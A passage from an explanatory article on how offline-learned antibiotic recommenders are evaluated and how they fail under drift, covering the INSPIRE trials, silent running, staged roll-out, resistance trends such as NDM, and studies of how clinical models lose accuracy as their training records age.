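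In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found similar trouble in more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on real records of intensive care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They evaluated learned policies alongside some that no doctor would use, such as picking doses at random. The table gives scores from one set of comparisons. Abnormal vital signs and death lower the score, so numbers closer to zero are better. The clinicians' recorded score was −4.39.

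| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Highest doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs for anyone | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 |

Random doses scored higher than the clinicians and three of the four learned policies under both evaluation methods, weighted importance sampling and the doubly robust estimate. Giving everyone the highest doses ranked second of the study's ten policies by the doubly robust estimate, but second to last by weighted importance sampling. The doubly robust estimate also ranked giving no drugs above what the clinicians did. The most likely explanation is that the evaluation methods were wrong. If so, a learned policy's good score from the same methods is not evidence that it would help patients.

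Luo, Pan and colleagues recommend including such naive policies in every study as a check. A hospital could do the same by evaluating a policy that picks antibiotics at random, and distrusting the evaluation method if that policy appears to beat the hospital's doctors. But the check can't detect drift. In the example of drugs A and B, choosing at random would have scored 83.5% on the five years of records, below A's 87%. The evaluation method would have passed the check, and A would still have failed in year six.

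### Six stages of evidence

Zhao proposes an "evidence ladder" for treatment policies, in which a good score on old records is an early result.

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match real care? | Clinicians' review of the states, treatments and outcomes |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks for missing data, hidden influences and changes over time |
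| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | Several evaluation methods, ranges of uncertainty, simple baselines |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible change? | Subgroups, shifted conditions, worst cases |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in practice? | Silent trials, randomised tests, controlled roll-out |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, response to drift, repeated audits |

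A hospital can use old records to complete the stages up to stress testing. Zhao finds that most published work stops there, and that intensive care studies commonly use only one or two databases. More immediate and irreversible treatments should require more evidence.

Change over time matters at several stages. In old records, a change in medical practice can look like the effect of a treatment. A stress test gives "false comfort" if its worst case leaves out the change that actually happens. Once a policy is in use, it alters the data. Zhao wants any material drift to lead to a review, a return to the previous version or a new prospective test, so a policy can lose a stage it has already passed. The ladder has no common threshold for drift, and each study is expected to state its own triggers for re-evaluation.

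### The INSPIRE trials

Four trials called INSPIRE tested antibiotic software on current patients at hospitals owned by the American company HCA Healthcare. Together they included 580,446 patients, according to *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026). The trials were *cluster-randomised*, meaning the researchers randomly assigned whole hospitals, not individual patients, to one of two groups.

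The software ran when a doctor ordered a broad-spectrum antibiotic for a patient outside intensive care during the first three days of their stay. It estimated the patient's risk of infection with the resistant bacteria that the drug is meant to cover. If the estimated risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a narrower drug, and the doctor could accept the recommendation with one click or override it. Doctors in this group also received training and feedback on their prescribing. The other hospitals continued their usual efforts to limit antibiotic use.

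| Infection | Hospitals | Baseline period | Trial period | Fall in early broad-spectrum use, compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary | 59 | April 2017 – September 2018 | April 2019 – June 2020 | 17% |
| Pneumonia | 59 | April 2017 – September 2018 | April 2019 – June 2020 | 28% |
| Skin and soft tissue | 92 | 2019 | 2023 | 28% |
| Abdominal | 92 | 2019 | 2023 | 35% |

The safety results were mostly reassuring. In *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024), 3.7% of patients in the prompt group later moved to intensive care, compared with 4.0% under usual care, and length of stay did not differ significantly. *Stewardship prompts to improve antibiotic selection for pneumonia* (Patient Safety Learning, 2024) reports no increase in either outcome, and *INSPIRE Trial* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues,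 2025) found no significant difference for skin infections.

The results of the abdominal trial were less certain. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2025) showed that hospital stays were not meaningfully longer with prompts, but its result for transfers to intensive care was indeterminate. The estimated transfer rate was 10% higher with prompts, and the 90% confidence interval ran from 1% lower to 23% higher. The paper concludes that the prompts did not increase transfers, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

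The urinary trial also showed that doctors often don't follow recommendations. Doctors who saw a prompt switched only 10.3% of those patients to a narrower drug. Much of the benefit came earlier, because doctors in the prompt group chose a broad drug first for 13.3% of patients, compared with 18.8% under usual care. An estimate from old records that assumed doctors would follow every recommendation would have missed both facts.

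The INSPIRE software estimated risks with decision trees, and an expert panel chose the 10% threshold, so the trials did not test a policy learned from records. They are good evidence that risk estimates can safely reduce broad-spectrum antibiotic use in most of these patients, but not that offline learning finds better treatments.

### How old were the risk estimates?

The urinary risk model used the records of 304,584 patients at 140 hospitals. The main text of the trial report doesn't give the years the records cover. If nobody updated the model during the trial, the newest records were at least 15 months old when the trial ended.

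Resistance changed little in the meantime. Among patients with cultures, the share with one important group of resistant bacteria rose from 7.3% to 8.0% under usual care and from 7.2% to 7.6% with prompts. The software classified more than 94% of patients as low-risk, and fewer than 6% of these turned out to have resistant bacteria. Their average risk could have risen by about two thirds before it reached the 10% threshold. The trial shows that the estimates were good enough for 2019 and 2020, when resistance was changing slowly, but it didn't test them during a sudden rise.

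### A trial can go out of date too

Critics of the sceptics reply that a trial's results also reflect only the period in which it was run. Randomisation removes hidden differences between the patients who receive each drug, but it doesn't stop the bacteria from changing after the trial.

The records of drugs A and B were as good as a randomised trial, because patients received A or B regardless of how ill they were. A trial over the same five years would therefore have led to the same mistake. A trial in year three would have shown A ahead by 8 points, more than three standard errors. Only a trial in year five would have shown A falling behind.

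Trials are also slow. If a new drug cures 85% of patients and the old one 80%, a trial needs about 1,400 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The invented hospital would need almost two years to recruit that many, and more than five years to recruit enough to detect a 3-point difference. Large hospital networks can recruit faster, but the last patients in the urinary trial received treatment in June 2020, and the results were not published until April 2024. A hospital that consults the trial in December 2026 is relying on data from patients treated more than six years earlier.

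Delaying use can also harm patients. If a recommender had the same advantage over doctors as the one in Boston, each year of delay would lead a hospital with 800 patients a year to give about 23 more of them an ineffective drug.

A trial may also miss active change. In INSPIRE, resistance rose less at the hospitals with prompts, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. If bacteria spread between hospitals in the two groups, the new prescribing will also affect the comparison group, and the trial will underestimate any benefit or harm.

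Frequent retraining also complicates trials, because the version tested may no longer be in use when the results arrive. Researchers could instead test the whole procedure, including the updates. The results would apply to later versions as long as the procedure kept working.

### Silent running

In *silent running*, the software records predictions for current patients without showing them to doctors. The urinary trial did this in its usual-care hospitals, where the software stored each patient's estimated risk without displaying a prompt. Patients face no risk from bad advice, and the hospital can compare the predictions with laboratory results within days.

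This can be much faster than a trial. Suppose the software predicts a 10% risk of resistance for a group of patients whose risk has risen to 17.5%. About 120 cultures would give an 80% chance of detecting the error. At 50 cultures a week, collecting them would take less than three weeks. In the example of A and B, the hospital could have postponed the switch and run the new policy silently for the first three months of year six, while doctors continued to give each drug to half the patients. A would have looked worse than B about 95% of the time.

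Silent running is statistically similar to a test on later records, but it also shows whether the software works with the information available when the doctor prescribes. In the urinary trial's prompt group, doctors had entered a urinary infection as the reason for the antibiotic in only 64% of patients who left hospital with that diagnosis. A study that selected patients by final diagnosis would include many for whom the live software might never show a prompt.

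Silent running can't show whether doctors will follow the advice, or how patients would have responded to a drug they didn't receive. It also can't reveal active change, because the policy doesn't affect anyone's treatment during silent running.

### Staged roll-out

A *staged roll-out* introduces the policy in a few wards or hospitals and extends it only if the results are good. It can show how doctors react and whether patients recover, while limiting the number of people at risk. INSPIRE had phase-in periods of five or six months, and in the urinary trial broad-spectrum use had fallen by the third month.

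Suppose 59 hospitals like the invented one all switch to drug A on the same day, and each monitors only its own patients. With a good alarm, each would have about ten extra treatment failures before switching back, or about 590 in total. If one hospital switched first and warned the others, the total would be about ten. Having one hospital go first helps less if the bacteria differ between hospitals, because success there would then be weak evidence about the rest.

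Hospitals still waiting to adopt the new policy also provide a comparison from the same period. If cure rates fall equally at hospitals with and without the policy, a general rise in resistance is a more likely cause than the policy's choice of drugs. Randomizing the order in which hospitals adopt the policy makes this comparison fairer.

A hospital can get some of its evidence from trials and the rest from silent running, because what they measure goes out of date at different speeds. How doctors respond to a prompt probably changes slowly, so a hospital could reasonably still rely on INSPIRE for that. The accuracy of a 10% risk estimate depends on the local bacteria, so the hospital would need to check it again with recent cultures before using each new version.

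## How fast and how suddenly does resistance change?

The best way to handle drift depends largely on how resistance changes. If it rises a little each year, frequent retraining keeps a policy roughly right, and forecasting may work better. A sudden jump follows no trend in the records, so a hospital has to rely on alarms, a fallback and limits it set in advance. Surveillance data show both patterns, as well as long stable periods and falls.

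### How bacteria become resistant

Some resistance comes from *mutations*, which are copying errors in a bacterium's own DNA. A single mutation is enough to make a bacterium fully resistant to certain drugs. More often, one mutation gives partial protection that a higher dose can overcome. Full resistance then takes several mutations, so the drug gradually becomes less effective.

Bacteria can also pick up a complete resistance gene from other bacteria, even from another species. Many of these genes are on *plasmids*, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. One transfer can make an already common strain resistant to a whole class of drugs, with no earlier decline in susceptibility to serve as a warning. A hospital can also receive a patient who carries a strain that became resistant elsewhere. The hospital's records then show a sudden rise in resistance, although the strain may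 have been spreading in other places for years.

NDM (New Delhi metallo-beta-lactamase) is an enzyme that breaks down carbapenems, the antibiotics doctors keep for serious infections. *Changing carbapenemase distribution in Klebsiella pneumoniae and Escherichia coli in the EU/EEA* (European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, 2026) compared samples of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of severe hospital infections, from 21 countries. Among samples that carbapenems no longer reliably killed, the share with an NDM gene rose from 20% in 2019 to 50% in late 2025. Older strains with the gene spread, new ones appeared, and a strain long associated with a different enzyme, KPC, acquired the NDM gene. Some of the rise may come from a change in the mix of countries, because Italy supplied 31% of the samples in 2019 and 10% in 2025.

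However resistance starts, it then has to spread. If a resistant strain has a constant advantage over its rivals, its odds grow by the same factor *g* every year:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,g^{\,t}$$

Here *p<sub>t</sub>* is the resistance rate after *t* years. If the rate starts at 0.1% and the odds triple each year, it rises to 0.3%, 0.9%, 2.6%, 7.5%, 19.6% and 42% over the next six years. A straight line fitted to the first five values predicts 7.4% for the sixth, but the true value is 19.6%. A line fitted to the logarithms of the odds predicts it exactly. Some apparent jumps are therefore smooth growth that was too small to detect earlier. A hospital with 800 samples a year would find only about three resistant ones in total in the first two years, too few to fit any curve.

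### Slow change in common infections

The World Health Organization (WHO) tracks resistance in many combinations of drug and bacterium worldwide. *Antibiotic resistance surges globally, UN health agency warns* (Mishra, 2025) reports that resistance rose in more than 40% of these combinations between 2018 and 2023, by an average of 5% to 15% a year. It did not clearly rise in more than half. The increases are almost certainly relative, since 15 percentage points a year would add 75 points in five years. At those speeds, 10% resistance would grow to between 12.8% and 20.1% after five years.

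Resistance rates in Europe have moved less. ECDC's *Antimicrobial resistance in the EU/EEA (EARS-Net)* (2025) covers bloodstream infections and meningitis in 30 countries. Between 2020 and 2024, the average resistance rate rose in only about a quarter of the combinations of bacteria and antibiotics, and by no more than 2.2 percentage points in total. For most combinations, resistance fell significantly or showed no significant trend.

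The trend looks much worse when measured by the number of resistant infections per 100,000 people, which rose in 70% of the combinations, by as much as 129%. But infections with susceptible bacteria became more common too. Bloodstream infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae* increased by 32% overall, so the number that resisted fluoroquinolones (the class that includes ciprofloxacin) went up even though their share went down. Public health agencies need to know the number of resistant infections, but a doctor choosing a drug for someone who is already infected needs to know the share.

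Averages over many hospitals also hide local jumps. In Canada, infections with bacteria that make carbapenem-destroying enzymes grew along a fairly regular exponential curve from 2010 to 2023. But *The evolving epidemiology of Carbapenemase-producing Enterobacterales in Canadian acute care facilities, 2010–2023* reports that 7 of 97 hospitals had 53% of the infections that patients caught in healthcare in 2023. A recommender at one of those seven hospitals would have had to handle a much faster change than the national curve suggests.

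### The fastest recent rises

NDM was rare in the United States ten years ago. In 2016 a woman in Nevada died of a *Klebsiella* infection that resisted all 26 antibiotics available to her doctors, and investigators thought she had caught it in India (CIDRAP's *The resistance gene that's causing 'nightmares' in US hospitals*). In data from 29 states, infections with NDM-producing bacteria rose by 461% between 2019 and 2023, while those with KPC-producing bacteria declined (CIDRAP's *US lab data show sharp increase in superbug incidence*). The NDM rate started very low. epocrates' *CDC warns of surge in deadly drug-resistant bacteria* (2025) reports a rise from 0.25 to 1.35 cases per 100,000 people, so a hospital serving half a million people would have gone from about one case a year to seven. That hospital would need years to collect enough samples for an alarm of its own.

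For patients whose bacteria make enzymes that break down carbapenems, the change is as fast as in the invented example of drugs A and B. Ansari, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Increase in blaNDM among Carbapenemase-Producing, Carbapenem-Resistant Enterobacterales, United States, 2016–2023*, tested 1,288 carbapenem-resistant bacteria that make these enzymes. The share with NDM rose from 5.4% to 39.8% in seven years, or about 5 percentage points a year. They used a convenience sample from ten sites, so the national share may differ, but cases also rose in New York City. Devinney, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Notes from the Field*, counted 58 cases with NDM there in 2019 and 388 in 2024. Several newer drugs that work against KPC, including ceftazidime-avibactam, fail against NDM. *Occurrence of β-lactamases among Enterobacterales isolates from 22 US hospitals* reports that, in records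 up to 2022, ceftazidime-avibactam still worked against 94% of carbapenem-resistant samples. A recommender that learned from such records would rate the drug too highly wherever NDM has since become dominant.

Local change can be even more abrupt. *Molecular Characterisation and Descriptive Analysis of Carbapenemase-Producing Enterobacterales* reports that the enzyme group that includes NDM made up 3.3% of samples in 2019–2022 and 41.4% in 2023–2025. In the study's fitted smooth trend, the odds grew by 52% a year, which would multiply them by about four between the midpoints of the two periods. The odds actually rose about twentyfold, so the trend misses most of the change.

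Canada saw a similar unexpected jump. *Healthcare-associated infections and antimicrobial resistance in Canadian acute care hospitals, 2019–2023* reports that hospitals there found NDM on its own in 104, 80, 85 and 131 samples in the years from 2019 to 2022. A straight line through those numbers predicts about 122 for 2023, but the actual count was 317. More hospitals reported that year, and infections with any such enzyme rose less steeply, from 111 to 162, so wider testing may explain part of the jump.

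A pathogen can also be missing from old records. US hospitals first detected the drug-resistant fungus *Candida auris* about ten years ago. It caused 4,523 infections in 2023, ten times as many as in 2019, according to CIDRAP's *CDC report shows rise in drug-resistant infections, deaths in US*.

### Falls and reversals

Resistance can also decrease. In the 22 US hospitals, the share of samples resistant to carbapenems fell from 3.2% in 2013 to 1.0% in 2022, even as NDM appeared. In the European Union, bloodstream infections with MRSA, a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many common antibiotics, have fallen by about a fifth since 2019.

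European figures also allow a small test of forecasting. In December 2023, ECDC director Andrea Ammon described progress up to 2022 in *Намаляване на антибиотичната резистентност* ("Reducing antibiotic resistance"). Libnanews' *Antibioresistance* (2026) reports the results for 2025, published on November 18, 2026. The table shows changes since 2019 in bloodstream infections per 100,000 people. The last column extends a straight line from 2019 through 2022.

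| Bacteria | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Straight-line forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRSA | −12.2% | −20.4% | −19% | −24.4% |
| *E. coli* resistant to third-generation cephalosporins | −16.8% | +5.9% | +16.4% | −33.6% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* resistant to carbapenems | almost +50% | +61% | +72% | almost +100% |

The line predicts the right direction for MRSA and *Klebsiella* but is 50 points off for *E. coli*. In 2023 Ammon wrote that the EU had already met its 2030 target for these *E. coli* infections, but two years later they were well above their 2019 level. Repeating the 2022 figure would have given a closer forecast than the line for both *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*. A line through two data points is a crude forecast, and COVID-19 disrupted hospital care in 2020 and 2021. However, a hospital forecasting in 2023 would have had the same disrupted years in its records.

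### Gonorrhoea treatments since the 1930s

Gonorrhoea has become resistant to one standard treatment after another. Doctors began using sulfonamides in the 1930s, and by the late 1940s more than 90% of tested strains were resistant. Penicillin replaced them and remained in use for about four decades. Mutations gradually made it less effective, and doctors kept raising the dose, which had reached 4.8 million units by the 1970s. In 1976 laboratories in Britain and the United States found strains with a plasmid gene for an enzyme that destroys penicillin, and higher doses no longer helped against these strains. Early cases were linked to Southeast Asia and West Africa. A sudden genetic change need not cause a sudden change in the resistance rate, however. The new strains took years to spread, so penicillin remained a recommended treatment in the United States until the late 1980s.

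Ciprofloxacin became a recommended US treatment for gonorrhoea in 1993. Fewer than 1% of samples were resistant in 2001, but about 13% were in the first half of 2006. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) withdrew its recommendation in stages: for Hawaii in 2000, California in 2002, men who have sex with men in 2004, and everyone in April 2007. Health agencies usually aim to drop a gonorrhoea drug once resistance reaches 5%, and the national rate passed that level in 2004. Yearly data were frequent enough to reveal the problem, but the CDC took about three more years to withdraw the recommendation nationally.

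The CDC acted much earlier with cefixime, a cephalosporin taken by mouth. It stopped recommending the drug as a first choice in August 2012, after the share of samples with reduced susceptibility had risen from 0.1% in 2006 to 1.5% in 2011. By 2013 the share had fallen to 0.4%. In December 2020 the CDC stopped recommending azithromycin, which doctors had given alongside an injection of ceftriaxone, after reduced susceptibility had risen from 0.6% to 4.6% in five years. A recommender retrained every year could have followed most of these declines in susceptibility. Finding another drug to switch to was harder. HealthDay's *CDC Names The 4 Most Dangerous Superbugs In The U.S.* (2026) describes gonorrhoea as now resistant to nearly every antibiotic.

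### COVID-19 antibodies that stopped working within weeks

Viruses can change much faster. Monoclonal antibodies for COVID-19 are laboratory-made proteins that attach to a particular spot on the virus's surface, and a mutation at that spot can stop them from attaching. The FDA authorised several for emergency use, then withdrew them or stopped their use as new variants spread.

| Treatment | Authorised | Use ended across the US | Variants responsible |
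|---|---|---|---|
| Bamlanivimab alone | November 2020 | April 2021 | Several early variants |
| Casirivimab with imdevimab | November 2020 | January 2022 | Omicron |
| Sotrovimab | May 2021 | April 2022 | Omicron BA.2 |
| Bebtelovimab | February 2022 | November 2022 | Omicron BQ.1 and BQ.1.1 |

In a large trial before Omicron, casirivimab with imdevimab cut hospital admissions and deaths by about 70%. The United States confirmed its first Omicron case on December 1, 2021. By mid-January 2022 the variant caused more than 99% of cases, and on January 24 the FDA ended use of the treatment. A policy trained on records from 2021 would have recommended the treatment with high confidence, and a forecast from those records would have supported the same choice. Retraining on patients' outcomes would have been too slow, because it takes weeks to learn who ends up in hospital.

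Laboratories tested the antibodies against the new variant within weeks of its discovery, and genetic sequencing showed how quickly it was spreading. Both kinds of data came early enough for regulators to act before many treatments had failed.

A treatment could also become useful again. Distribution of bamlanivimab with a second antibody, etesevimab, stopped nationwide in June 2021 because of resistant variants. It resumed from late August, after those variants had been displaced by Delta, which the pair could still block. The agency allowed the pair's use only in states where resistant variants made up at most 5% of cases. This rule compared recent local data with a limit set in advance and needed no forecast.

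Bacterial resistance rarely changes this quickly. A respiratory virus passes from person to person within days, so a fitter variant can replace all the others in a couple of months. *E. coli* can live in a person's gut for years, and many strains coexist, so replacement usually takes much longer. The antibody history is better evidence of how completely a policy can fail than of how often antibiotic policies fail.

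### When the laboratory moves the cut-off

Some jumps in recorded resistance occur because a clinical breakpoint changed, even though the bacteria did not. To test a sample, a laboratory finds the lowest concentration of the drug that stops the bacteria from growing, called the *minimum inhibitory concentration* (MIC), and compares it with the breakpoint. In 2019 the main US standards body lowered its ciprofloxacin breakpoints for *E. coli* and related bacteria. Previously, an MIC of up to 1 milligram per litre counted as susceptible and 4 or more as resistant. The new limits were 0.25 and 1.

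Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 samples with these results:

| MIC (mg/L) | Samples | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 820 | Susceptible | Susceptible |
| 0.5 | 50 | Susceptible | Intermediate |
| 1 | 40 | Susceptible | Resistant |
| 2 | 10 | Intermediate | Resistant |
| 4 or more | 80 | Resistant | Resistant |

Under the new breakpoints, the resistance rate goes from 8% to 13%, and the susceptible share drops from 91% to 82%. A hospital that requires 90% susceptibility for empirical treatment would stop using the drug, although the bacteria have not changed. The new labels may well be better, since standards bodies revise breakpoints when they learn more about which infections a normal dose can cure. But a model trained on both sets of labels would learn a rise in resistance that never happened, and a forecast would continue that rise. If laboratories in a region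 adopt the new breakpoints in different years, the data can look like a strain spreading from one hospital to the next.

Researchers can correct for this if the laboratory kept the MICs, but laboratories often reported only the labels. ECDC notes that the underlying measurements are missing for a large part of Europe's data. Since 2019, ECDC has accepted only results that use the European breakpoints. Earlier data could follow other standards, so a series that crosses that year may contain an artificial jump.

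Changes in what an agency counts can have the same effect. The CDC estimated 2.8 million drug-resistant infections a year in 2019 and 9.7 million in 2026, but it warns against comparing the two totals. Discover's *New CDC Report Puts Drug-Resistant Infections at 9.7 Million* explains that the newer figure includes milder infections such as strep throat, and that one widened category contributes about 2 million.

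### Late figures from unusual patients

Surveillance reports often describe resistance as it was several years earlier. WHO published its data for 2023 in October 2025, and the CDC's October 2026 report also uses data from 2023. Europe is quicker, with figures for 2025 published in November 2026. The delay matters little when resistance changes slowly. A resistance rate of 10% that grows by 15% a year would reach about 13% in the 22 months between the end of 2023 and WHO's report. The delay matters more when resistance spreads quickly. NDM infections in the United States were growing by about 50% a year, and at that pace they would have doubled between the end of 2023 and September 2025, when the CDC published its figures for 2023.

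ECDC also uses only bacteria from blood and spinal fluid, to make countries more comparable. That leaves out nearly everyone with a simple bladder infection, whose bacteria are often easier to treat. The share of the population covered ranges from 15% in Romania to 100% in several other countries. Of the 1,993 laboratories that reported for 2024, only 791 had reported every year since 2020, so new participants alone can create an apparent trend. ECDC checks for this by repeating its analysis with only the laboratories that reported every year.

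Data on resistance genes are even less complete. Only 40% to 54% of New York City's carbapenem-resistant cases between 2019 and 2024 had a test result showing which enzyme the bacteria made, according to *Carbapenem-resistant Enterobacterales surveillance and increase in New Delhi Metallo-β-lactamase producing CRE*. If doctors order the test mainly for patients whose treatment is failing, the NDM enzyme will look more common than it is.

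### Finding the pattern for one drug in one place

In common infections, resistance usually changes slowly and unevenly, often by a percentage point or less a year, with falls as well as rises. This favours retraining on recent records. The case for forecasting is weaker because trends often level off or reverse, though a curve fitted to the odds of resistance could help when a strain is clearly spreading. Rarely, a new gene or strain takes over. This affects few patients, mostly people who are already very ill, and carbapenem-resistant infections of this kind kill 30% to 50% of them, according to an estimate in CIDRAP's July 2026 article on NDM. The average yearly change is a poor guide to the limits and fallbacks these patients need.

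To find out which pattern it faces, a hospital needs dated results for each bacterium and drug, with the original MICs and the reason for each culture. A single yearly antibiogram isn't enough. At a resistance rate of 10%, 800 samples a year give a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for the difference between two years, so a rise of one point a year takes about three years to stand out from chance variation. Pooling samples with neighbouring hospitals shortens this, provided the same laboratories contribute throughout. A jump to 25% would show up in the hospital's own results within weeks.

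Gene tests or sequencing of resistant samples can help explain a rise in resistance. If many unrelated strains are slowly becoming resistant across a region, the cause is probably widespread, such as heavy use of the drug, and next year's rate is likely to be close to this year's. If most of the new cases share one strain or one plasmid, the hospital may be at the start of a much steeper rise. Even a few such cases are a reason to check, before the overall resistance rate rises, whether the fallback drug works against those bacteria.

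## Do models trained on old records give worse antibiotic advice?

How much drift matters for antibiotic recommenders depends on how quickly their advice gets worse after training. If it gets worse within months, a safety guarantee based on old records is of little use by the time a hospital adopts the policy. The failure of such guarantees is mostly a theoretical problem for a model whose advice is almost as good five years after training. Researchers have found models of both kinds.

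Most of them report a model's *AUROC*, which is the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen resistant infection than to a randomly chosen susceptible one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Two recommenders trained on Boston records

CIDRAP's *Researchers create algorithm to improve antibiotic UTI treatment* describes a recommender for uncomplicated urinary infections that Kanjilal and colleagues trained on data from 10,053 women treated between 2007 and 2013. It predicts the probability of resistance to each of four drugs, then applies cut-offs to find the narrowest-spectrum drug that is likely to work. When tested on women treated from 2014 to 2016, it recommended second-line drugs for 11%, about a third as often as the doctors did. It recommended a drug that the bacteria resisted in 9.8% of cases, 18% less often than the doctors did. In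 1,157 cases, it recommended a first-line drug where the doctor had chosen a second-line one. The bacteria were susceptible to the first-line drug in 1,066 of these cases (92%).

Some of the training records were nine years old by the end of the test, yet the advice was still better than the doctors' choices. This doesn't show that the predictions aged well, because they were weak to begin with and had little accuracy to lose. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* (Yuan, Luk and colleagues, 2025) lists AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.64 for Kanjilal's models, only slightly better than chance, and 0.61 to 0.77 for women with earlier resistance or antibiotic use. Following the national treatment guidelines perfectly would have led to an ineffective drug in 10.7% of cases, which would have achieved more than half of the improvement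 over the doctors without any model. The models' recommendations stay useful as long as the first-line drugs work, and resistance to those drugs hardly changed in Boston during the study.

The newer recommender from Howard and colleagues uses 15 models. Thirteen predict whether each antibiotic would work, one predicts *C. difficile* infection and one predicts toxic reactions. In a simulation with 336 emergency patients, the recommender's choice would have worked against the bacteria in 83.6% of cases, compared with 79.5% for the doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. The World Health Organization wants doctors to favour a group of mostly narrow-spectrum antibiotics that it calls Access drugs. The recommender chose an effective Access drug in 75.6% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the doctors, a much clearer difference. However, these patients came from the same years as the training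 records, 2008 to 2019, so the simulation did not test whether the advice gets worse as the records age.

Howard and colleagues tested ageing separately by dividing the records into four three-year periods, training each model on one period and testing it on all four. The *C. difficile* model had the largest gap in AUROC, scoring 0.893 when trained on the oldest period and tested on the newest, but 0.607 when trained on the newest and tested on 2014–2016. If ageing were the cause, the model trained on the oldest records should have done worse on the newest patients. A shortage of cases is a more likely explanation, because only 474 of 86,682 patients developed the infection. When the researchers cut the training data from 14% of the records to 2%, the *C. difficile* model's AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.661. The 13 antibiotic models all had smaller gaps, but they could still have aged substantially.

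### Stable predictions in Oxford

Yuan and colleagues compared old and new models using 4,709 bloodstream infections from four Oxford teaching hospitals. The infections were caused by Enterobacterales, the group of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*. Models trained on infections from 2017 to 2021 predicted resistance to seven antibiotics in 2022 with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74. On 2023 infections, these models did about as well as models retrained from scratch on all the records through 2022 and models updated with only the 2022 records.

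Resistance rates were fairly steady throughout, so this was an easy test. The models also received recent local resistance rates as an input, so their predictions could respond to a general rise in resistance even without retraining. The study could also have missed a moderate decline in accuracy. In 2022, for example, only 78 infections were resistant to ceftriaxone, and the 95% confidence interval for that drug's AUROC ran from 0.67 to 0.80.

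The study's comparison with doctors is closer to what a safety guarantee covers. Among 919 patients in 2022 and 2023, the doctors' first choice of beta-lactam (the class that includes penicillins and cephalosporins) worked against the bacteria in 70% of cases. The original models would have raised this to 75% with roughly the same total use of each drug. With different cut-offs, they would have reached 79% while giving an unnecessarily broad drug to about as many patients as the doctors did. One to two years after training, the models still beat existing practice. A guideline that simply replaced the two narrowest drugs with ceftriaxone would have reached 89%, but 65% of patients would then have received a broader drug than they needed.

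### Mass-spectrometry models that aged within months

Many laboratories identify bacteria by mass spectrometry. A model can use the same measurements to predict resistance about a day before the susceptibility results arrive. Wiesmann, Enders and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning*, tested how long such models stay accurate. They trained models on samples that a university hospital in Münster, Germany, collected in 2023, and tracked the models' performance over three half-years to June 2025.

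Most of the models got steadily worse. Within 18 months, AUROC fell by 0.10 for oxacillin resistance in *Staphylococcus aureus*, by 0.19 for ciprofloxacin resistance in *E. coli*, and by 0.25 for piperacillin-tazobactam resistance in *Klebsiella*. The best *Klebsiella* model for that drug scored 0.81 when the researchers split the records from 2023 and 2024 at random, and a fall of 0.25 from about that level would leave a model only slightly better than guessing.

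Most resistance rates in Münster stayed about the same during this time, so neither an antibiogram nor an alarm that tracks only resistance rates would have given much sign of the decline. To notice it, the hospital would have had to compare the models' predictions with the later laboratory results.

The starting scores may have been somewhat too high. *Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction* warns that random splits can put closely related bacteria in both the training and test data, which makes a model look better than it is. Wiesmann and colleagues kept samples from the same treatment case together, but the training and test data could still include different patients with the same strain. This overlap could explain part of the first drop in accuracy, but not why accuracy kept falling from one half-year to the next.

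They also compared their data with records from Basel, Switzerland, from 2015 to 2018. AUROC fell by between 0.065 and 0.225 when models trained on one city's samples were tested on the other's. *Generalizable machine learning models for rapid antimicrobial resistance prediction* examined years and hospitals separately, using 54,283 spectra from four Swiss laboratories. It measured the *area under the precision-recall curve*, which is high when a model finds most of the resistant samples with few false alarms. Random guessing scored between 0.15 and 0.25 on these data.

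Testing models on samples from a different year lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.21 on average, depending on the test year, and testing them at a different hospital lowered it by 0.27 to 0.44. The year comparison included models trained on later samples and tested on earlier ones, and the amount of training data varied greatly between years, so not all of that loss comes from ageing. Training on three hospitals and using more detailed descriptions of the spectra and drugs reduced the average loss at a new hospital from 36 to 24 points on a 100-point scale. A model bought from elsewhere may therefore lose more accuracy from the change of hospital than from a year or more of ageing.

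A study from Taiwan found no decline in performance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Large-Scale Samples Based Rapid Detection of Ciprofloxacin Resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae*, used 15,782 samples from one hospital. They trained models on samples from June 2013 to June 2017 and tested them on samples from the following eight months. The two best models had an AUROC of 0.89. The researchers then divided the later samples into 23 successive groups of 100 and found no downward trend in AUROC, although the mix of apparent strains had been shifting and resistance had risen from 25.5% in 2014 to 29.1% in 2017. Each group had only about 30 resistant samples, so its AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, and a small decline would be hard to see. The AUROCs of all four types of model rose and fell together, which suggests that some groups of samples were harder to classify.

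### A collapse in one Romanian hospital

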